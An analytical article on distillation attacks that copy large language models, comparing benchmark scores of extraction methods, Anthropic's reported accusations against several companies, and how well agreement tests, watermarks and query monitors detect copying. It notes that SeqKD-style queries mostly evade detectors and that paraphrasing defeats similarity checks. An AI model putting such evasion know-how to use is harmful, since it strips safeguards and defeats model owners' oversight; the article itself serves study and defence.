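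F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Liu and colleagues rescaled it so that unrelated texts score around zero and identical texts score one. They also measured repetition:

repetition = 1 − (distinct four-word sequences / all four-word sequences)

A response that contains 100 four-word sequences, only 54 of them distinct, has a repetition score of 0.46.

| Method | Accuracy (rank) | Textual similarity (rank) | Repetition (rank, lowest first) |
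|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% (1) | 0.338 (2) | 0.122 (3) |
| SeqKD | 61.10% (2) | 0.337 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% (3) | 0.073 (6) | 0.055 (1) |
| QEDKS | 59.10% (4) | 0.349 (1) | 0.119 (2) |
| LoRD | 57.41% (5) | 0.289 (4) | 0.188 (5) |
| GAD | 55.80% (6) | 0.148 (5) | 0.563 (6) |

The measures disagree most clearly on Model Leeching. Its surrogate was within 0.07 points of the highest accuracy but had by far the lowest similarity. The method trains only on the short answer in each response, so its surrogate can learn to solve the tasks without learning to write like the target. GAD's surrogate repeated itself constantly but scored highest on the arithmetic test.

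Many of the smaller differences mean little. With tests of this size, sampling error alone gives each average accuracy a margin of about one percentage point, so the top three methods are effectively tied. Liu and colleagues ran SeqKD again in another experiment, apparently with the same models and number of queries, and got an accuracy of 58.29% and a similarity of 0.374. The two runs differ by more than the spread among the first four methods in accuracy and among the first three in similarity.

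The benchmark also gives no scores for the target or for Llama 3.1 8B before the attack, so we can't tell how much the surrogates gained from it. The gain was probably small, because the four methods that Liu and colleagues tried with only 100 queries already produced surrogates with accuracies between 59.9% and 61.7% and similarities between 0.337 and 0.350. Most of that accuracy, and perhaps most of the similarity, must have come from Meta's own training of Llama 3.1 8B.

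Sending more queries separated the measures further.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 | Similarity, 100 | Similarity, 10,000 | Repetition, 100 | Repetition, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 60.5% | 0.343 | 0.139 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.4% | 0.344 | 0.159 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 57.7% | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 56.3% | 0.337 | −0.009 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

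For SeqKD, accuracy hardly changed while similarity fell by more than half, whereas QEDKS lost two points of accuracy with no change in similarity. One reason may be that in five of the six tests, the evaluator checks which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't write anything. A surrogate that has started to repeat itself can still do well on these tests, although a customer would notice the fault immediately.

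Whether the rankings agree also depends on the models. Liu and colleagues ran three of the methods on another pair, with Qwen2.5 72B as the target and Qwen2.5 7B as the starting surrogate. Accuracy and similarity gave the same ranking for this pair, with QEDKS first (63.3% accuracy, 0.142 similarity), SODA second and SeqKD third. With the Llama models, QEDKS was the least accurate of the three.

### What textual similarity leaves out

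A textual similarity score doesn't measure whether either response is right. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "take 50 mg twice a day" get a high score because the wording is almost the same, but only one may be safe. Conversely, a surrogate that answers "42" gets a low score against a target that reaches 42 after a page of working, although someone who only needs the number could use either.

The score is also an average over prompts, so it can hide complete disagreement on rare but important ones. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 prompts ask for help with a crime, and the target refuses them all while the surrogate answers them all. Even if similarity on those prompts drops from 0.34 to zero, the overall score falls by only 0.0034, less than a third of the gap between the top two methods in the benchmark. If each response were instead labeled as a refusal or an answer, and the models agreed on every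 other prompt, label fidelity would still be 99%.

Developers worry that copies will lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. Anthropic was accusing competitors of copying its model Claude, so the claim needs independent tests.

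A surrogate will probably lose some of its target's safeguards. An attacker who wants coding skills will mostly collect answers about code, and few of those are refusals. Some developers also run separate filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers, and training on the model's answers doesn't copy the filter. But the surrogate may start as a model that its own developer has already trained to refuse, and those refusals might survive the copying.

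A direct test would give the target, the surrogate and the surrogate's starting model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that look similar. Suppose the target refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests, the surrogate 300, and the starting model 420. The surrogate accepts many requests that the target refuses, including some that its starting model refused before the training. If the starting model had also refused only 300, the surrogate would be equally unsafe, but we would have no evidence that copying made it less safe. The harmless requests would identify a surrogate that refuses indiscriminately.

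### What reports about deployed services measured

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's responses as training material. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* notes that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month, and that Anthropic later made one against Alibaba.

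Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. ThePrint reports Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports those for Moonshot. All the figures in the next table are Anthropic's own.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
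|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million | 5,380 |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so one can't add the figures together.

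These numbers measure the size of the alleged campaigns. We can't tell from them how many of the exchanges were used for training, how much the accused companies' models improved, or how similar those models became to Claude. We also can't infer similarity from the number of exchanges. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 made two surrogates less accurate and three less similar to the target.

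Establishing behavioural equivalence would require running both models on the same prompts and comparing the outcomes that matter for a given use. But a company that distils Claude to improve its own model at programming may only want better code, whether or not its model behaves like Claude. Claude's owner could have a legitimate complaint even if the two models rarely gave the same response. The relevant measurement would be how much better the company's model performs than one it trained in the same way without Claude's responses.

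High agreement between two services can also mean that one is relaying the other's answers. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic says that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the responses as its own. If so, the two services would have agreed almost perfectly on those requests, because Claude was answering in both cases. Relaying answers does not require training a surrogate, although Anthropic says that Moonshot also used the responses for training.

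### Agreement as evidence of copying

Anthropic's accusations rest on other evidence. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that Anthropic identified the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and metadata that pointed to individual researchers. Such records can show who sent the queries, but not that a particular model learned from the answers. Comparing that model's behaviour with Claude's could help to establish this.

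Simple agreement did badly at this task in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested DuFFin, which gives a suspected model multiple-choice questions and counts how often it picks the same option as the target. They used 508 questions, with Qwen2.5 72B as the target. Three of the models in the table were trained on the target's answers in their experiment, and four were not.

| Model | Learned from the target's answers in the experiment | Agreement with the target |
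|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | No | 70.5% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, the surrogates' starting model | No | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Yes | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Yes | 25.2% |

Flagging every model with more than 50% agreement as a copy would wrongly flag two models and miss all three copies. If we pair each copy with each of the other models, the copy has the higher agreement with the target in only two of the 12 pairs.

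This is probably because agreement on such questions mostly reflects ability. The target often picks the right option, so any model that answers well will often agree with it. Similarly, Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet network agreed closely with a target it had never queried.

The test put the method at a disadvantage in two ways. Three of the four comparison models come from the target's developer, which may have trained them on similar data, so they aren't fully unrelated to the target. The copies had also learned from only 1,000 queries, and a copy trained on millions might resemble its target more. But the fourth comparison model, Mistral 7B, comes from another company and still agreed with the target more often than two of the copies did.

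Low similarity doesn't rule out copying, because a copier could make a surrogate's text much less like the target's and still keep most of the benefit. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased the target's responses before training surrogates on them, the surrogates' textual similarity to the target fell by more than half, while accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.6 points.

Hidden patterns planted in the target's responses were also unreliable evidence, though in principle they should be better. One of the three systems in the benchmark, Radioactivity, reports a p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance if the suspect had not learned it. The p-value was about 0.000000025 for the QEDKS surrogate trained on marked responses, and almost the same for one trained on unmarked responses. The second surrogate couldn't have learned the pattern, so the low p-value isn't reliable evidence that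 the first one did.

Monitoring incoming queries detected only some attacks. Two detectors flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS queries, whose templates and follow-up questions are easy to recognise, but each flagged at most one of the 20 SeqKD batches, which look like ordinary use. Neither raised a false alarm, but Liu and colleagues tested only four batches of harmless queries. A detector that wrongly flags half of all harmless batches would still pass such a test about 6% of the time.

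Agreement becomes more useful when the owner concentrates on answers that independent models rarely give. Suppose an owner collects 20 unusual errors made by the target. Tests on other models show that a known copy repeats each error with a probability of 40%, and an independent model with a probability of 10%. If the suspect repeats k of the 20, the result is

(0.4 / 0.1)ᵏ × (0.6 / 0.9)²⁰⁻ᵏ

times as likely for a copy as for an independent model. With nine repeated errors, this ratio is about 3,000. With five, it is only about 2.3, although five is more than twice the number we would expect from an independent model.

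The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if several concern the same topic. The 10% could also be too low if the comparison models are weaker than the suspect or come from companies that use very different training data, and the evidence would then look stronger than it is. The owner should select the errors before looking at the suspect's answers, because a search through thousands of prompts will turn up some coincidences between any two models.

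Even strong evidence of this kind would show only that the two models' answers have a common source, not who collected them. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic alleges that another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from outside vendors. A model trained this way could repeat Claude's unusual errors even if its developer had never queried Claude.
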